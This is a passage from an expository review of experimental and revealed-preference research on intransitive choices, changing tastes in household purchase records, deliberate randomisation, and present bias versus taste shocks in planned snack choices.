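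The same method separates slips from cyclic preferences. With an error rate of 10%, a person with a transitive ranking has about an 8% chance of producing a particular cycle through a single error, and less than a 1% chance of producing it twice in the same block. Someone who really has that cyclic preference shows it both times in 53% of blocks.

### Are repeated answers independent?

To judge significance, Regenwetter and colleagues had to assume that a person's 20 answers to a question were independent and identically distributed, like tosses of the same coin. Birnbaum tested this assumption on their data by comparing every round of questions with every other round. For 15 of the 18 participants, answers agreed less the further apart the rounds were. If agreement had not depended on the gap, the chance of finding this pattern in so many participants would have been 0.4%. He concluded that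 preferences had drifted during the session.

Cha, Choi, Regenwetter and two colleagues disputed this in *Reply* (2013). They applied a different test, which counts how often a person's answer changes from one presentation of a question to the next. About 3% of their 540 tests were significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They also simulated data in which answers were independent, and found that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests varied with the underlying choice probabilities. Birnbaum had tested only one of the three sets of gambles. When Cha and colleagues ran his tests on all three, no participant had significant results in every set, even though questions from the three sets alternated throughout the session.

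The complaint about false alarms is weak. In the simulations, the version of Birnbaum's test that looks for drift had a false alarm rate between 4.3% and 6.4%, instead of 5%. But in each set of gambles, Cha and colleagues themselves found significant drift in five of the 18 participants, or 28%. Their own test could also easily miss a slow drift. Someone who chooses each gamble equally often should change her answer about 9.5 times in 19 opportunities, and the test flags her only if she changes it five times or fewer, or 14 times or more. The lack of agreement among the three sets is a better objection, and suggests that any drift was small or affected only some gambles.

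As Cha and colleagues note, the triangle inequality still holds if the mixture of rankings changes over time, so a person who is always transitive will not fail it merely because her tastes drift. The more serious risk is that someone with cyclic preferences for part of a session will pass if the experimenter averages over the whole session.

### Reversals over two hours

Birnbaum later ran an experiment that can detect such a person (*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, 2021). Twenty-four students each completed 30 short sessions within two hours, and every session contained each of the 12 main questions twice. He set aside two students who answered almost at random.

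The payout of each gamble depended on the colour of a marble. In one set, X paid $15 on red, $15 on white and $3 on blue. Y paid $10 on any colour. Z paid $27 on red and $5 on white or blue. X paid more than Y on red and white, Y paid more than Z on white and blue, and Z paid more than X on red and blue. Someone who always picks the gamble that pays more on most colours therefore has a cyclic preference, choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

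Most of the students were transitive most of the time. But after allowing for errors, seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic true preferences in at least part of the experiment. One held the cycle just described almost throughout. Another gave mixed answers for 21 sessions, then moved to that cycle for all four sets of gambles and answered with perfect consistency in the last eight sessions. This student's overall percentages satisfied every triangle inequality, so the older test would not have detected the cycle.

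Fourteen of the 22 students changed their true preferences during the two hours. For 21 of the 22, reversals became more common as the gap between sessions grew. The median correlation between the gap and the number of reversals was 0.79. The correlation is high because the increase was steady, but the increase was modest, from 13.5% of answers reversed within a session to 18.1% between sessions.

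A reversal rate of 13.5% within a session corresponds to an error rate of about 7%. If every student had that error rate, the rise to 18.1% between sessions would mean that true preferences had changed about 6% of the time. Most reversals were therefore errors, even between sessions. Someone choosing at random would reverse half the time, so a reversal is 3.7 times as probable from a random chooser as from these students within a session, and 2.8 times as probable between sessions. A reversal had become noticeably weaker evidence of random choice within two hours, at least for choices between unfamiliar gambles.

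If the students had drawn a new ranking at random for each session, they would have reversed equally often at every gap, rather than steadily more often as the gap grew. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, instead model preferences that usually carry over from one session to the next and shift gradually, which produces more reversals at longer gaps. The model does not explain why preferences shift, but Birnbaum suggested in his earlier comment that participants may come to understand their own preferences better as they answer more questions. The student who ended with eight perfectly consistent sessions may have settled on a rule during the task rather than acquired a new taste.

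### Near-ties

Most of these experiments require participants to choose one option even if they are indifferent, which alone can create cycles. Suppose a participant does not care which of Tversky's five gambles she gets and chooses at random each time. If she sees each of the ten pairs 21 times, so that no pair can end in a tie, her majority choices can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns. Only 120 of them match a ranking of the five gambles, so she has an 88% chance of showing at least one cycle in her majority choices, although she has no strict preferences.

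Exact indifference is probably rare, but people also make more errors when two options are close. Birnbaum's earlier comment covers 327 people who chose between versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes about 100 times as large. Their error rates were 11% to 13% for neighbouring gambles and 4% to 10% for those further apart. Some of these errors may be purely perceptual. He notes that people who lift two gold coins weighing 100 and 105 grams judge the lighter one to be heavier about 20% of the time. He suspects that any real intransitivity in Tversky's experiment arose similarly, because neighbouring discs looked identical.

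These mistakes also cost little. Choosing the wrong one of two neighbouring gambles in Tversky's list lowers the average payout by at most 12 cents, while choosing a instead of e lowers it by 37 cents. A cycle among neighbouring gambles is therefore weaker evidence about a person's judgement than one that involves a and e.

Other options are hard to choose between even though they are very different. In an example that Birnbaum repeats, a person has no preference between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome and picks each half the time. She would always take a trip to Rome plus $1 over a trip to Rome, but the extra dollar does not settle the choice with Paris, so she still picks Paris half the time. A quarter of the time, she will choose Rome over Paris, Paris over Rome plus $1, and Rome plus $1 over Rome, which is a cycle. Someone who answers all three questions at random produces a cycle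 equally often, yet she has neither made a slip nor changed her mind. The natural explanation is that she cannot fully rank Paris against Rome, which violates completeness rather than transitivity.

### Varying one's answers on purpose

Someone in this position may decide to pick Paris sometimes and Rome at other times. To find out whether people do this, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants to choose between lotteries. In one part, the same question came up three times, with many others in between, and nobody told the participants to expect this. In another part, they answered a question three times in a row and knew in advance that they would. At the end, the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

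When the repeats were far apart, 90% of participants gave different answers to at least one repeated question, compared with 71% when the repeats came one after another. Neither forgetting nor a slow drift in tastes can explain the switches between consecutive repeats. Most participants who switched this way said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. When participants could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin choose for them, 29% did so at least once.

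Almost all the switching happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, but these were not always the questions with the closest expected utilities. In a later experiment, reported in *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva held one option fixed, varied the other and let people randomise between them. Most people randomised on most questions, over ranges of values described in the abstract as "very large", so deliberate variation is not just a way of settling near-ties.

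An agent who maximises expected utility would never pay for a coin toss to choose between two lotteries. The toss has an expected utility halfway between those of the lotteries, so it cannot beat the better one, and the fee makes it worse. Paying for the toss violates the independence axiom, but it makes sense under some other theories. Suppose a person is unsure how to value risky prizes and judges each lottery by its worst valuation. Under one valuation, the first lottery is worth $10 and the second $4, and under another, the values are reversed. Each lottery therefore has a worst valuation of $4. The coin toss is worth more than $4 but less than $10 under both valuations, so its worst valuation is higher than that of either lottery.

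Deliberate variation complicates both of the earlier approaches. The true-and-error model assumes that preferences over the two options are fixed and that every departure from them is a slip, so it counts any deliberate variation within a block as error. Agranov and Ortoleva admit that their data could also fit a model in which preferences change between consecutive questions, though participants' stated reasons favour deliberate variation.

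Switching between answers can also be deliberate when an experiment pays out only one randomly chosen answer, as the one with crisps and juice did. A participant who picks each of two lotteries in half of the repeats gives herself an equal chance of playing either. This doesn't explain the passer-by who refuses an ice cream and then accepts one a second later, because the vendor acts on every answer.

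### Asking people to reconsider

Repeating a question shows how often a person's answers change, but not which answer she would stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment helps to identify that answer because people could revise either their choices or the rules they had endorsed. We would expect someone who pressed the wrong key to correct the choice and keep the rule, and someone who endorses her cyclic preference to keep her choices and drop the rule.

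People were less willing to revise choices that broke the opposite rules, so the experimenter pointing out a conflict was probably not the only reason people corrected their cycles. Near-ties are harder to identify this way, because someone who barely cares which gamble she gets loses almost nothing by changing her choice, so her revision does not show that the original choice was an error.

People may also respond differently to a conflict in their choices if they see the reasoning that led to it. Tversky ran a second experiment in which students chose between college applicants, and none of those he interviewed had realised that their preferences were intransitive. When shown the record, one student said "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky then explained the rule he thought the student had followed, which was to ignore small differences in intellectual ability and decide on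 the other scores. The student called it a reasonable way to choose.

A participant who reviews her choices a few minutes after making them probably still has the same preferences, so any correction is evidence about what she wanted when she chose. If she reviewed them a year later, she might change an answer because her tastes had changed, and the experimenter could not tell whether the original choice had been a mistake.

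## Preference change in long records of purchases

An experimenter can keep a session short enough that participants' tastes barely change, but an economist studying ordinary shopping usually needs months of purchases to have enough to test. In records this long, most households violate GARP, the condition that purchases must meet to fit one stable utility function. These households may have chosen badly or changed their preferences, or the records may be imperfect.

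### Households over several years

Echenique and colleagues applied their money pump index to the grocery purchases of 494 households in a large Midwestern US city. Checkout scanners at four shops recorded what each household bought between June 1991 and June 1993. A household that stocks up during a sale may buy nothing the following week, so the researchers added up purchases over four-week periods and compared each household's 26 baskets. They found that 396 households (80%) violated GARP at least once. Most violations were small, with a typical index of about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month.

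Some of these violations may come from errors in the prices. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, although some shoppers paid less with coupons, because the data show a coupon only when someone redeemed it. They tested whether errors of this size could make a consistent shopper look inconsistent, and could not rule this out for any of the violations. The test is biased towards finding people rational, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of their size before it ruled out this explanation for even 5% of the violations.

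Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, studied 977 households in Denver over 24 months, sorting their groceries into drinks, meals and snacks. They found violations in 69% of the households. They measured severity as the cost of the cheapest set of comparisons that could be discarded to leave no cycle, as a share of total spending. In the earlier fruit example, either purchase could be discarded as evidence at a cost of 3, out of total spending of 18, so the measure is one sixth. The Denver households averaged 0.16%, and the worst scored 2.68%. Simulated households that chose at random from the same budgets averaged 0.45%, so the real households were more consistent than random ones, but the difference was smaller than one might expect from their low scores alone.

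Dean and Martin call households that fail the test irrational, but describe this in a footnote as "really a linguistic shortcut". A household may have had good reasons to change what it bought. Sorting goods into categories can also create violations that were not in the original purchases. For example, someone whose choices between steak and mince are consistent may look inconsistent once both count as "meat" at one average price.

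*The World According to GARP* (Diaye, Gardes and Starzec, 2001) reports a much lower failure rate among Polish households. Only 240 of 3,630 violated GARP between 1987 and 1990, but there were only four baskets per household to compare. The table lists these studies alongside the two years of meat and vegetable purchases that Chen and colleagues collected.

| Study | Period | Baskets per household | Share violating GARP | Size of violations |
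|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues, US Midwest | 1991–93 | 26 | 80% | Money pump index of about 6% |
| Dean and Martin, Denver | 1993–95 | 24 | 69% | 0.16% of spending to remove all cycles |
| Chen and colleagues, southern China | 2019–20 | 24 | 84.5% | Afriat's index of 0.946 |
| Diaye and colleagues, Poland | 1987–90 | 4 | 6.6% | Afriat's index of at least 0.99 for 45% of violators |

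Diaye and colleagues also describe a Swiss panel from 1975 to 1989 in which half of all households violated GARP, including every household with at least 60 months of records. Nineteen households stayed in the panel for all 180 months. Each of their records contains 16,110 pairs of baskets, and one inconsistent pair is enough to violate GARP. A longer record therefore gives a household more chances to make a mistake as well as more time to change its tastes.

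Two comparisons help separate these effects. Dean and Martin divided their two years into fortnights instead of months, which doubled the number of baskets without lengthening the period. Almost every household then violated GARP, and the average cost of removing the cycles tripled to 0.48%. But the households did about as well as before compared with random choosers, so the extra violations probably came mostly from the extra opportunities to violate GARP.

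Chen and colleagues took 938 customers with four years of records and combined each customer's purchases from every possible pair of years, so each combined record covered 24 months but the gap between the years varied. The share of customers who beat at least 95% of shuffled versions of their own record averaged 25% for neighbouring years and 25% for years two apart, and was 18% for 2018 and 2021, the only pair three years apart. A drop would be expected if tastes slowly changed, but this one rests on a single pair of years, and the figures for neighbouring years alone range from 22% to 30%.

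### Changed preferences or bad choices?

The Polish households lived through the change from a planned to a market economy, when prices rose by 60%, 251% and 586% in successive years. Diaye and colleagues conclude that all 240 violators were rational and had changed their preferences. They note that every violation was a direct reversal between two surveys, like the fruit purchases, rather than a longer cycle. Cyclic preferences cannot explain a direct reversal, because even someone who has them does not strictly prefer each of two baskets to the other. The household must therefore have chosen badly or changed its preferences.

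Diaye and colleagues rule out bad choices by assuming that households always pick what they most prefer, and they cite a broad consensus among theorists in support. They therefore assume that preferences changed, without testing it. By this reasoning, any direct reversal would count as a change in preferences, even if the purchases were foolish.

Violations were more likely in households whose size or spending per person had changed, especially between 1989 and 1990. This is some independent evidence that the households' circumstances had changed. The paper suggests that queues, shortages and subsistence needs raised the effective prices of some goods above their recorded prices. That is not a preference change in the sense of a new ranking of fully described outcomes. A woman who has to queue for three hours to buy meat in 1988, but not in 1990, may buy more of it in 1990 with the same preferences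 throughout, and so violate GARP because the recorded prices leave out the queue. Many of the violations were also so small that recording errors could explain them. If the test tolerates 1% of wasted spending, 109 of the 240 households pass.

Echenique and colleagues infer instead from their own data that preferences were stable. They argue that a household that switched between two utility functions would buy very different baskets at similar prices and so have a large money pump index, but most of the indices were small.

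But the profit from a two-basket money pump is the change in prices multiplied by the change in quantities, so it is small whenever prices barely move. Suppose a shopper buys ten apples when an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 0.95, and ten pears after the prices swap. Each time she spends 10 and could have bought the other basket for 9.50. Her purchases have switched completely, but the pump's profit is only 1 out of the 20 she spent, which gives a money pump index of 5%. An index of 6% is therefore compatible with a complete change of taste.

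Echenique and colleagues also studied ice cream, since the taste for it should change every year. If people want it more in summer, comparing summer with winter should reveal larger violations than comparing winter with spring. But the average index was smaller for summer and winter, at 1.52%, than for winter and spring, at 2.16%. The researchers suggest that shops may lower prices when demand peaks. Someone who buys more ice cream when it is cheaper satisfies GARP, even if she buys it because of the heat.

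### When almost any record passes

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a failure when there is one. GARP has power only if budgets cross, meaning each allows some baskets the other does not. Rising incomes can keep budgets from crossing. In the fruit example, the shopper spent 9 on each trip. The table shows what happens if she has more to spend on the second trip and picks at random among the baskets that use up her budget.

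| Spending on the second trip | Chance that a random shopper violates GARP |
|---|---|
| 9 | 11% |
| 12 | 9% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 18 or more | 0% |

With 18 to spend on the second trip, the shopper can afford any basket she could have bought on the first, even nine pears at the new price of 2 each. Her second purchase may therefore reveal a preference over her first. Her first purchase can't reveal a preference over any different basket she buys later, because she could not have afforded that basket on the first trip. She will therefore pass the consistency test even if she chooses both baskets at random.

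National statistics often contain budgets that seldom or never cross, so tests on them can miss a change in preferences. Diaye and colleagues describe a 1988 study by Chalfant and Alston of meat purchases in the United States from 1947 to 1983 and in Australia from 1961 to 1984. The tests treated each country as a single shopper and found no violations in the American data and only two in the Australian data, even though the axiom was slightly stricter than GARP. Diaye and colleagues attribute such results to this scarcity of crossing budgets, which would let a country pass even if it had lost much of its taste for beef over those decades.

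Surveys of individual households can have low power too. In the Polish panel, an average of 613 out of 3,630 simulated random choosers violated the axioms, so about 83% passed. Among the real households, 93% passed. A record without violations is therefore only 1.1 times as probable from a real household as from a random one, so it is almost no evidence that the household was rational.

Random choosers can also be a misleading benchmark. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their budgets at random, only three or four in 494 violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real households. Taken at face value, this result would make a violation strong evidence that a household was not choosing at random.

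When Dean and Martin used 38 food categories instead of three, random choosers almost never violated GARP, and the real households looked less rational than they did. The random choosers bought a little of everything each month, while real households bought from only about eight categories. When Dean and Martin simulated shoppers who divided their money as real households do, the real households again looked more rational than the simulated shoppers.

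Low power also makes it hard to detect differences in taste. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) returns to the Midwestern data, with purchases in 379 food categories, and compares households in pairs. GARP classifies almost every pair as compatible with shared preferences, although a more sensitive method finds considerable differences in their tastes. A test that cannot distinguish two families with different tastes would probably also miss an equally large change in one family's tastes.

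### The smallest change in taste

Since a violation may reflect changed tastes, one can ask how large the change would have to be. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a method for finding the smallest change that rationalises a record. They suppose that a shopper's utility at date t is

uₜ(q) = v(q) + αₜq¹

Here q is the basket, q¹ is the amount of one good in it, such as apples, and v is a base utility function that never changes. The number αₜ represents the consumer's taste for that good at date t. If αₜ falls, each apple is worth less to her, while her tastes for everything else stay the same.

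A record of prices pₜ and baskets qₜ fits this model if there are numbers vₜ, λₜ and αₜ, with λₜ positive, such that for every two dates s and t

vₛ − vₜ + αₜ(q¹ₛ − q¹ₜ) ≤ λₜpₜ·(qₛ − qₜ)

and αₜ ≤ λₜp¹ₜ. The number vₜ is the base utility of the basket she bought at date t, and λₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to her then. The first condition says that, given her tastes at date t, switching to any other basket in the record would have added no more utility than the extra money it cost was worth. The second prevents the base utility from falling as she gets more apples. If every αₜ is zero, these are the standard conditions for a stable utility function. Adams and colleagues set αₜ to zero at the first date, then find the solution with the smallest sum of squared αₜ.

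Suppose the two fruit trips were a year apart. On the first, an apple cost 2 and a pear 1, and the shopper bought four apples and one pear. On the second, the prices had swapped, and the shopper bought one apple and four pears. To keep the calculation simple, assume that a unit of money is worth one unit of utility on both trips and that the apple basket has a base utility of 0.

1. On the first trip she turned down the pear basket and 3 in change. The pear basket's base utility, v, must therefore be at most −3.
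2. On the second trip her taste for apples has changed by α. The apple basket is now worth 4α to her, and the pear basket v + α.
3. She turned down the apple basket and 3 in change, so v + α must be at least 4α + 3. This means that 3α is at most v − 3, which is at most −6.

The smallest change that fits is therefore α = −2, which means she behaved on the second trip as if an apple cost 3 instead of 1. If money could be worth more to her on one trip than on the other, the change could be smaller, but she would still have to treat an apple as if it cost more than 2. We cannot tell from the purchases which taste changed, because a greater liking for pears would also explain them.

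The formula ignores dates, so it would give the same answer if the trips were a second apart. But a change this large is much more plausible over a year than within a second. An observer can therefore use the method to work out how quickly the shopper's tastes must have changed to explain a violation, and compare that with what else they know about the shopper.

If a shopper buys a different amount of some good at every date, her purchases cannot show that she was irrational, however long the record. Adams and colleagues prove that some pattern of changes in her taste for that good will rationalise any such record. Suppose the good is tobacco, and its price at every date is raised so high that a basket with more tobacco always costs more than one with less, whatever else they contain. Each purchase then reveals a preference only over baskets with less tobacco, so the revealed preferences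 cannot form a cycle. The changes in taste make the shopper behave as if she faced those prices.

If she buys the same amount of tobacco on several dates, her record still passes by the same argument, provided her other purchases on those dates satisfy GARP among themselves.

Adams and colleagues applied the method to British smokers between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other everyday goods. The survey interviewed different households each year, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead, they followed the cohort aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided it into two groups by education, and estimated purchases for light, moderate and heavy smokers in each. This required assuming that smokers in each group kept the same rank in the share of their budget spent on tobacco. To keep the test's power high, the researchers estimated what each group would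 have bought with just enough money for its previous basket at the new prices.

The rise in price could not explain the fall in smoking in any of the six groups without some change in taste. Tastes shifted further away from tobacco among the more educated, but the difference between the education groups was statistically significant only for light and moderate smokers. Tastes changed least among the less educated heavy smokers, whose estimated share of spending on tobacco fell only from 10.7% to 9.4%. In several years, their tastes did not differ significantly from those in 1980.

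Some of this change in "taste" may have been a change in belief. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who thought smoking caused heart disease rose from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. A smoker who learns this may smoke less without valuing health or cigarettes any differently. The method counts either kind of change as a fall in α.

### Using the records of many people

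If tastes can change without limit, a record of one person's purchases cannot show that she was irrational, even if the budgets cross constantly. One response is to limit how much or how quickly tastes may change. Another is to leave change unrestricted and compare many people. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) take the second approach in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, using what they call the dynamic random utility model.

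In this model, each person has a utility function at each date and chooses the best available option according to it. Utility functions may differ in any way between people and from one date to the next. The only restriction is that their distribution must not depend on which options people face. An experimenter can make this plausible by assigning the options at random.

Suppose that, on the same day, half of a large crowd face the first trip's fruit prices and the other half face the second trip's, and each person has 9 to spend. As before, no single utility function for which more is better would lead someone to buy more than three apples at the first prices and more than three pears at the second. If 60% of the first half buy more than three apples and 60% of the second half buy more than three pears, at least 20% of people would have done both if they had faced both sets of prices. Some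 people's choices must therefore be inconsistent, even though each person made only one and no one's tastes had time to change.

Observing the same people on a second date allows a further test. Suppose that only 50% of the first half buy more than three apples and only 50% of the second half buy more than three pears, so that everyone can be consistent. The people who would buy more than three pears at the second prices must then be the same people who would not buy more than three apples at the first prices. A month later, everyone chooses between tea and coffee. If all the pear buyers in the second half choose tea, then everyone in the first half who did not buy more than three apples should also choose tea. If they choose coffee, the model fails. This failure shows up only when the two dates are combined, because the choices on each date look rational on their own.

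The model also implies that the share of people who choose an option on one date cannot depend on what the experimenter offers them on another. If people offered apples in January choose tea more often in February than people offered pears, the model is false, but they need not be irrational, since eating apples may have given them a taste for tea. Saving causes a similar problem, because what someone spends this month affects what she can afford next month. Kashaev and colleagues have a version of the model that allows for saving.

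The study tested the model on 2,135 people who made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries online. About 8% made choices that no fixed utility function could explain, but the study did not reject the model with changing utilities. The 8% may have changed their preferences or made errors. The model cannot distinguish the two, because it also allows people to misjudge their own utility from one choice to the next. A rejection would have shown that some people chose inconsistently, but not which ones. The method can therefore support a verdict about a population, but not about a particular person whose tastes may change.

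### How fast do tastes change?

To judge one person over a long period, an observer needs to know how much that person's tastes are likely to have changed. Chen and colleagues looked for changes in customers' tastes for meat and vegetables by scoring two parts of each customer's record on Afriat's index, first separately and then together. If a customer's tastes differ between the two parts, combining them should lower the score. Combining more purchases tends to lower the score anyway, so they compared the drop with the average drop for random splits of the same purchases.

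| Parts of the record | Drop in the index | Drop from random splits | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 and 2020 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.105 |
| Spring and autumn | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Spring and winter | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Autumn and winter | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.971 |
| Mealtimes and other times | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.004 |

They found no significant difference between the two years, but they did find significant differences between spring and both autumn and winter, and between times of day. In spring, customers shifted from meat towards vegetables, perhaps because many vegetables are freshest then. Tastes that vary with the season or the hour can therefore create inconsistencies within a year even if they hardly change from year to year. An observer can reduce this problem by comparing one spring with another. All these differences are small, though, so a modest change between the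 years could have gone unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues applied the same method to 22 investment decisions that participants made in one sitting and found that preferences differed between the first and second halves. Scores also improved, from 0.967 to 0.981, so participants were probably still working out what they wanted in an unfamiliar task. Someone who has bought vegetables for decades has less to work out, so her preferences may change less in a year than a new investor's do in half an hour.

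Changes in a person's tastes can also be compared with the differences in taste between people. Dean and Martin took 30 employed people under 40 who lived alone and treated their two years of purchases as if one shopper had made them all. Removing the cycles from the combined record cost almost 12% of spending, more than in any of 50 random simulations. Considered separately, the same people were on average more consistent than 73% of random choosers. Each person's tastes therefore seem to have changed much less over the two years than tastes differed between people. However, the method does not always detect differences between people. The 15 women's combined purchases were more consistent than 90% of random ones, although the women probably did not all have the same tastes.

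Tastes may change more when people's circumstances change. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether people have the same preferences in a couple as when single. Evidence from three household panels, including a Dutch panel and a Spanish survey that ran from 1985, points against stable preferences. The test also assumes that couples reach efficient compromises about what to buy, so this result may partly reflect how partners make decisions together. Still, an observer who finds that someone's purchases became inconsistent over ten years should at least check whether that person moved in with a partner during that time.

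## New information between a plan and a later choice

People also reverse decisions within days or weeks, long before their tastes could change permanently. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked whether someone who is free to reconsider a plan will keep to it. He assumed that she had correctly predicted her future wants and means, so she had learned nothing that would justify a change. If she still abandons the plan, she violates time consistency.

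An observer can rarely check whether an agent learned something new between making a plan and acting. In *Choice Reversal without Temptation*, Casari and Dragone (2015) give the example of a farmer who plans to grow a high-yield crop, learns before spring that the year will be unusually dry, and switches to a crop that tolerates drought. Someone who sees the plan and the planting but not the forecast could easily mistake this response to new information for a lack of resolve.

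### Present bias

The usual explanation for broken plans is present bias, the extra weight that people give to whatever happens now. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, use the standard formula for it. The value today of a stream of experiences is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δᵀu_T)

Here uₜ is the utility experienced t periods from now, δ is an ordinary discount factor that shrinks utility a little more with each period of delay, and β measures present bias. If β is 1, two future dates keep the same relative weight as they approach, and the person keeps to their plans. If β is below 1, everything in the future loses value compared with the present.

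Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1. A healthy snack gives a utility of 25 when eaten and 200 in the next period, while an unhealthy one gives 100 in each. At the moment of eating, the healthy snack is worth 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so the agent takes the unhealthy one. One period earlier, all of these utilities lie in the future, so the healthy snack is worth 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the unhealthy one 0.5 × 200 = 100. She therefore plans to eat the healthy snack, then reverses her choice without having learned anything new.

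### A snack chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen looked for this reversal among 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered each person a free snack to be delivered in a week, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. The experimenters came back at the promised time and, without mentioning the earlier choice, asked what each person wanted now. The four groups of 50 differed in whether people were hungry when they planned and when they ate.

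| Planned when / ate when | Planned a healthy snack | Healthy planners who switched | Unhealthy planners who switched | Took a healthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry / hungry | 22% | 82% | 5% | 8% |
| Full / hungry | 44% | 82% | 7% | 12% |
| Hungry / full | 56% | 69% | 0% | 18% |
| Full / full | 74% | 62% | 8% | 30% |

Overall, about 50% of people planned a healthy snack, but just under 20% took one on the day. About 70 people switched from healthy to unhealthy, and only about five switched the other way.

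Present bias would explain this, but people also seem to have misjudged their future appetite. In the table, among those who were going to eat just after lunch, 74% planned a healthy snack if they were full when they planned, but only 56% did if they were hungry. Their hunger that day had no bearing on what they would want a week later. This mistake in prediction could disrupt a plan even without present bias.

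Read and van Leeuwen argue that mistaken predictions cannot explain the whole shift towards unhealthy snacks. People who were equally hungry when planning and when choosing could predict what they would want from their current appetite, yet most of those who planned a healthy snack still switched. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. But matching the time of day makes people equally hungry only on average. Someone planning a snack for next Tuesday still doesn't know whether her lunch that day will be heavy or whether she will have had a bad morning.

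### The same figures without present bias

Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that people with no present bias and no mistaken beliefs could have produced these results. In their example, everyone has the same preferences. On the day, each person has an 80% chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance of feeling gorged and craving something healthy, in which case she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units. This craving is a taste shock, a temporary change in how much an option is worth to her. Her ranking of fully described outcomes, such as an apple when gorged, never changes.

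1. Someone who does not know in advance how she will feel compares the averages. The unhealthy snack's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she plans to have the healthy one.
2. Suppose 38% of people are in this position. The other 62% already know how they will feel, and a fifth of them, or 12.4% of everyone, plan a healthy snack.
3. The share planning a healthy snack is therefore 38% + 12.4%, or about 50%.
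4. On the day everyone knows how she feels, and only the 20% with a craving take the healthy snack.

Everyone who switches does so from the healthy snack to the unhealthy one, as did almost everyone who switched in Amsterdam. Strack and Taubinsky put the share who switch at 38%, but a fifth of the uninformed planners crave the healthy snack and stick with it, so the correct figure is about 30%.

The example works because a plan depends on how strongly a person might prefer each option, while her choice on the day shows only which one she prefers. A rare but strong craving can determine the plan even though most people will want something else when the time comes. Similarly, a traveller might book refundable tickets in case she has to cancel, yet usually take the trip.

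In this imaginary population, about 60% of the people who plan a healthy snack take an unhealthy one. Even if present-biased people always switched, they would do so only about 1.7 times as often as time-consistent people. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that a colleague was present-biased would therefore raise that estimate to only about 62% after seeing her plan an apple and then take the chocolate.

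### What would rule out time consistency?

Strack and Taubinsky go on to prove how difficult it is to rule out such explanations. They call whatever the agent learns between the plan and the later choice the state, written ω, and its probability f_ω. If u(x, ω) is the utility of option x in state ω, a time-consistent agent ranks the options on the day by u(x, ω). In advance, she ranks them by the average

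Σ f_ω u(x, ω)

The observer sees her advance ranking and how often she has each ranking later, but not the states themselves. Write x ⪯₀ y if she ranks y at least as high as x in advance, and x ⪯_ω y if she does so in state ω. The data contain a simple dominance violation if there are two options x and y such that

x ⪯₀ y, but y ⪯_ω x in every state ω

with at least one of these preferences strict. For example, she plans an apple in preference to crisps, but whatever happens in the meantime, she always prefers crisps when the day comes.

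Their Theorem 1 covers options that lie along a line, such as the share of a job to do today. It assumes that her later rankings are strict and single-peaked, meaning that in every state one point on the line is best and options get worse the further they are from it on either side. If the observer also knows her complete advance ranking, her behaviour fits some time-consistent utility function if and only if there is no simple dominance violation. If the observer knows only part of the advance ranking, the data must also be free of longer cycles that combine her advance preferences with preferences she has in every state.

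One direction of the proof is simple. If crisps are better in every state, they are also better on average, so a time-consistent agent cannot prefer the apple in advance. For complete rankings, the other direction goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose no time-consistent utility function fits. Take all the utility functions that match her advance ranking, and all the average utilities that her later rankings allow. These two sets do not overlap.
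2. Both sets are convex, so a plane can separate them. The plane has one coefficient for each option, and the coefficients add up to zero. The positive and negative ones can therefore be read as two lotteries over the options, which the advance ranking and the later rankings order in opposite ways.
3. Take the option she ranks lowest in advance. If it beats some other option in every state, that is already a simple dominance violation.
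4. If it doesn't, single-peakedness makes it possible to lower its average utility as far as one likes without affecting the other options. The plane could then separate the sets only if this option's coefficient were zero, so it can be dropped.
5. Repeating this eventually leaves a pair of options whose order is always reversed.

The result requires single-peakedness. Strack and Taubinsky give an example with two states and six options, numbered from worst to best in the advance ranking. From worst to best, the order is 2, 3, 6, 1, 4, 5 in one state and 4, 1, 2, 5, 6, 3 in the other. No pair's advance ranking is reversed in both states. But an equal chance of 1, 3 or 5 is worse in advance than an equal chance of 2, 4 or 6, and better in both states. Averaging utilities across the states could not produce this reversal, so these choices rule out time consistency.

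For a choice between two snacks, or for dividing a job between two days, the theorem makes time inconsistency very hard to show. Someone who plans to do half a job today and half later violates time consistency only if she moves away from half in the same direction every time. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind with a simple dominance violation. They also assume that the observer knows the exact frequency of every later ranking, which no experiment provides. Most experiments record one revision per person, so researchers have to treat people who made the same plan as identical.

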